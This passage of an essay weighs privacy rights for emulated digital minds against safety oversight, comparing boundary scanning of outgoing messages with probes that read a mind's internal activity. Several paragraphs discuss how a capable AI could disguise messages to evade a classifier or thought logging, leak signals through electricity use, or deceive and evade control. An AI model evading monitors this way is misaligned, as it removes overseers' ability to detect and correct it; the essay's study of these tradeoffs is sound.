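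Bostrom and Shulman gave their inspector full access so that it could look inside the mind. It might find the prisoner or the abused character, but it would do so by reading Ana's thoughts, and the scheme would no longer check only inputs and outputs.

### Thought and expression

Human rights law already has a boundary similar to the one around Ana. *Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum* (2022), a policy brief, distinguishes the "forum internum", the internal side of freedom of thought, from the thoughts people express. Governments may sometimes restrict expression, for example to prevent threats, but the forum internum has stronger protection. In *Freedom of thought* (2021), a report to the United Nations, Shaheed examined several proposed elements of the right to freedom of thought, including the freedom not to disclose one's thoughts and freedom from punishment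 for them.

Boundary scanning would fit this distinction quite well, because it would check what Ana said to others but not her thoughts. However, what people say to others is often private too, and the scanner would check Ana's words even if nobody suspected her of anything.

The boundary is harder to draw for software than for a person. If Ana stores a note to herself on a remote server, the note crosses the boundary, but it is more like a diary entry than a letter. If she runs across two data centres, even her thoughts travel over a network. A law would have to define the boundary by the data's purpose, since its physical path could be misleading, but Ana could then try to pass off a letter to Ben as a note to herself.

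Mind crime is a deeper problem for the distinction, because it involves an inner act that harms someone else. I think a narrow exception would be justified for an inner process that had a victim of its own, since the reasons for protecting thoughts don't extend to abusing another person. But an inspector would have to look at a great many innocent thoughts to find one that has a victim. If the inspector then forgot the innocent thoughts, that would repair most of the damage if privacy means that nobody ends up knowing your secrets, but not if it means control over who looks, because the damage would occur as soon as the inspector looked without permission.

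Not every digital mind would have a claim to this protection. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses "thought logging", or recording what an AI system believes and wants. He notes that few people think current AI systems have privacy rights, but that a conscious AI capable of full rational reflection might have rights like ours, which thought logging could violate. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects more broadly that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too anthropomorphic and tries to adapt the spirit of human rights declarations to minds that may not fit them. The objection is fair for unfamiliar AI systems but weaker for an emulation of Ana, who would remember being human and might care about her privacy as much as before.

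### The case for a compromise

Without some form of checking, it is hard to see why anyone would agree to host a sealed mind. A company would be running a program it couldn't read and that might be much cleverer than its staff. Governments would worry about what the program might do, and would probably ban such hosting or insist on access to everything inside. Ana would then be exposed to the copying and tampering that Christiano wanted to prevent.

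Boundary scanning would let outsiders check almost every way an emulated person could harm them, because a program in a data centre can affect the outside world only through what it sends out, with narrow exceptions such as leaking signals through its electricity use. She would keep her memories, private thoughts and protection against torture. If she has done nothing wrong, this is much better for her than a host with full access.

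Privacy might also make digital minds more willing to cooperate. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that if AI systems have no legal rights, they will have reasons to deceive people and evade control, and people will have to monitor them ever more closely. A mind whose privacy was protected would have more to lose by breaking the rules. This is speculative, and a mind with dangerous aims might use its privacy to pursue them, but the argument is reasonable for minds that mostly want to be left alone.

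The inner scanner is the better design for this compromise, as long as it rarely flags a message and its mistakes do little harm. It could delay a flagged message, tell Ana why, and let her withdraw it or release it for review. A gateway would be easier to operate and correct, but it would give a company or government a readable copy of everything she said to anyone.

### The case from oversight

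People responsible for safety could reply that the scheme hides the most useful evidence. A plan is easiest to stop before the mind acts on it, but a boundary scanner checks only what the mind chooses to send, and those messages may look harmless. A mind more capable than the classifier will probably be better at disguising messages than the classifier is at detecting them.

Experience with current models gives some support to this view. Anthropic's separate classifier missed substantially more attacks without the probe that reads the model's internal activity. Chalmers expects that a sophisticated AI could find many ways to evade thought logging, so reading a mind's internal activity may not be enough on its own either. That is a reason to use both methods, but encryption would rule out the probe unless the builder put it inside the encrypted environment.

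Bostrom and Shulman think that misaligned or criminal AIs, those with aims dangerous to others, might need close surveillance during some phases of the transition to advanced AI. They also suggest that AIs restricted for public safety may deserve compensation later. On this view, a new AI system whose aims nobody understands should not run encrypted at all, even with a scanner. I find this convincing for such systems, but much less so for an emulation of a known person, whose mind we would not normally read just because she might commit a crime.

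### The case from privacy

Ana could object that the scheme would subject her to more complete surveillance than any human has experienced. A program would examine every word she said and everything she perceived, for as long as she existed. The rules could also expand. Bostrom and Shulman mention that gambling laws, drug prohibitions and minimum wages might one day apply inside computers. Each would give someone a reason to add a category to the scanner.

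Releasing only a verdict doesn't answer this objection, because a government can use verdicts to enforce a bad law. It could punish a dissident mind for a message that nobody had read. Garfinkel makes the same point about privacy-preserving surveillance in general, and warns that removing privacy concerns as an obstacle would be harmful if the law were unjust.

Such a system might also be very hard to undo. Shulman speculated that a government staffed by copied minds with identical loyalties might have one monitor for every resident, and could replace the monitors with fresh copies before their views changed. He thought this could enforce a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. A boundary scanner would need far fewer resources. Human dissidents have been able to meet in a kitchen or a park, but Ana could meet Ben only through the boundary. If the scanner blocked any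 discussion of abolishing it, she and the other minds would have nowhere to organise against it.
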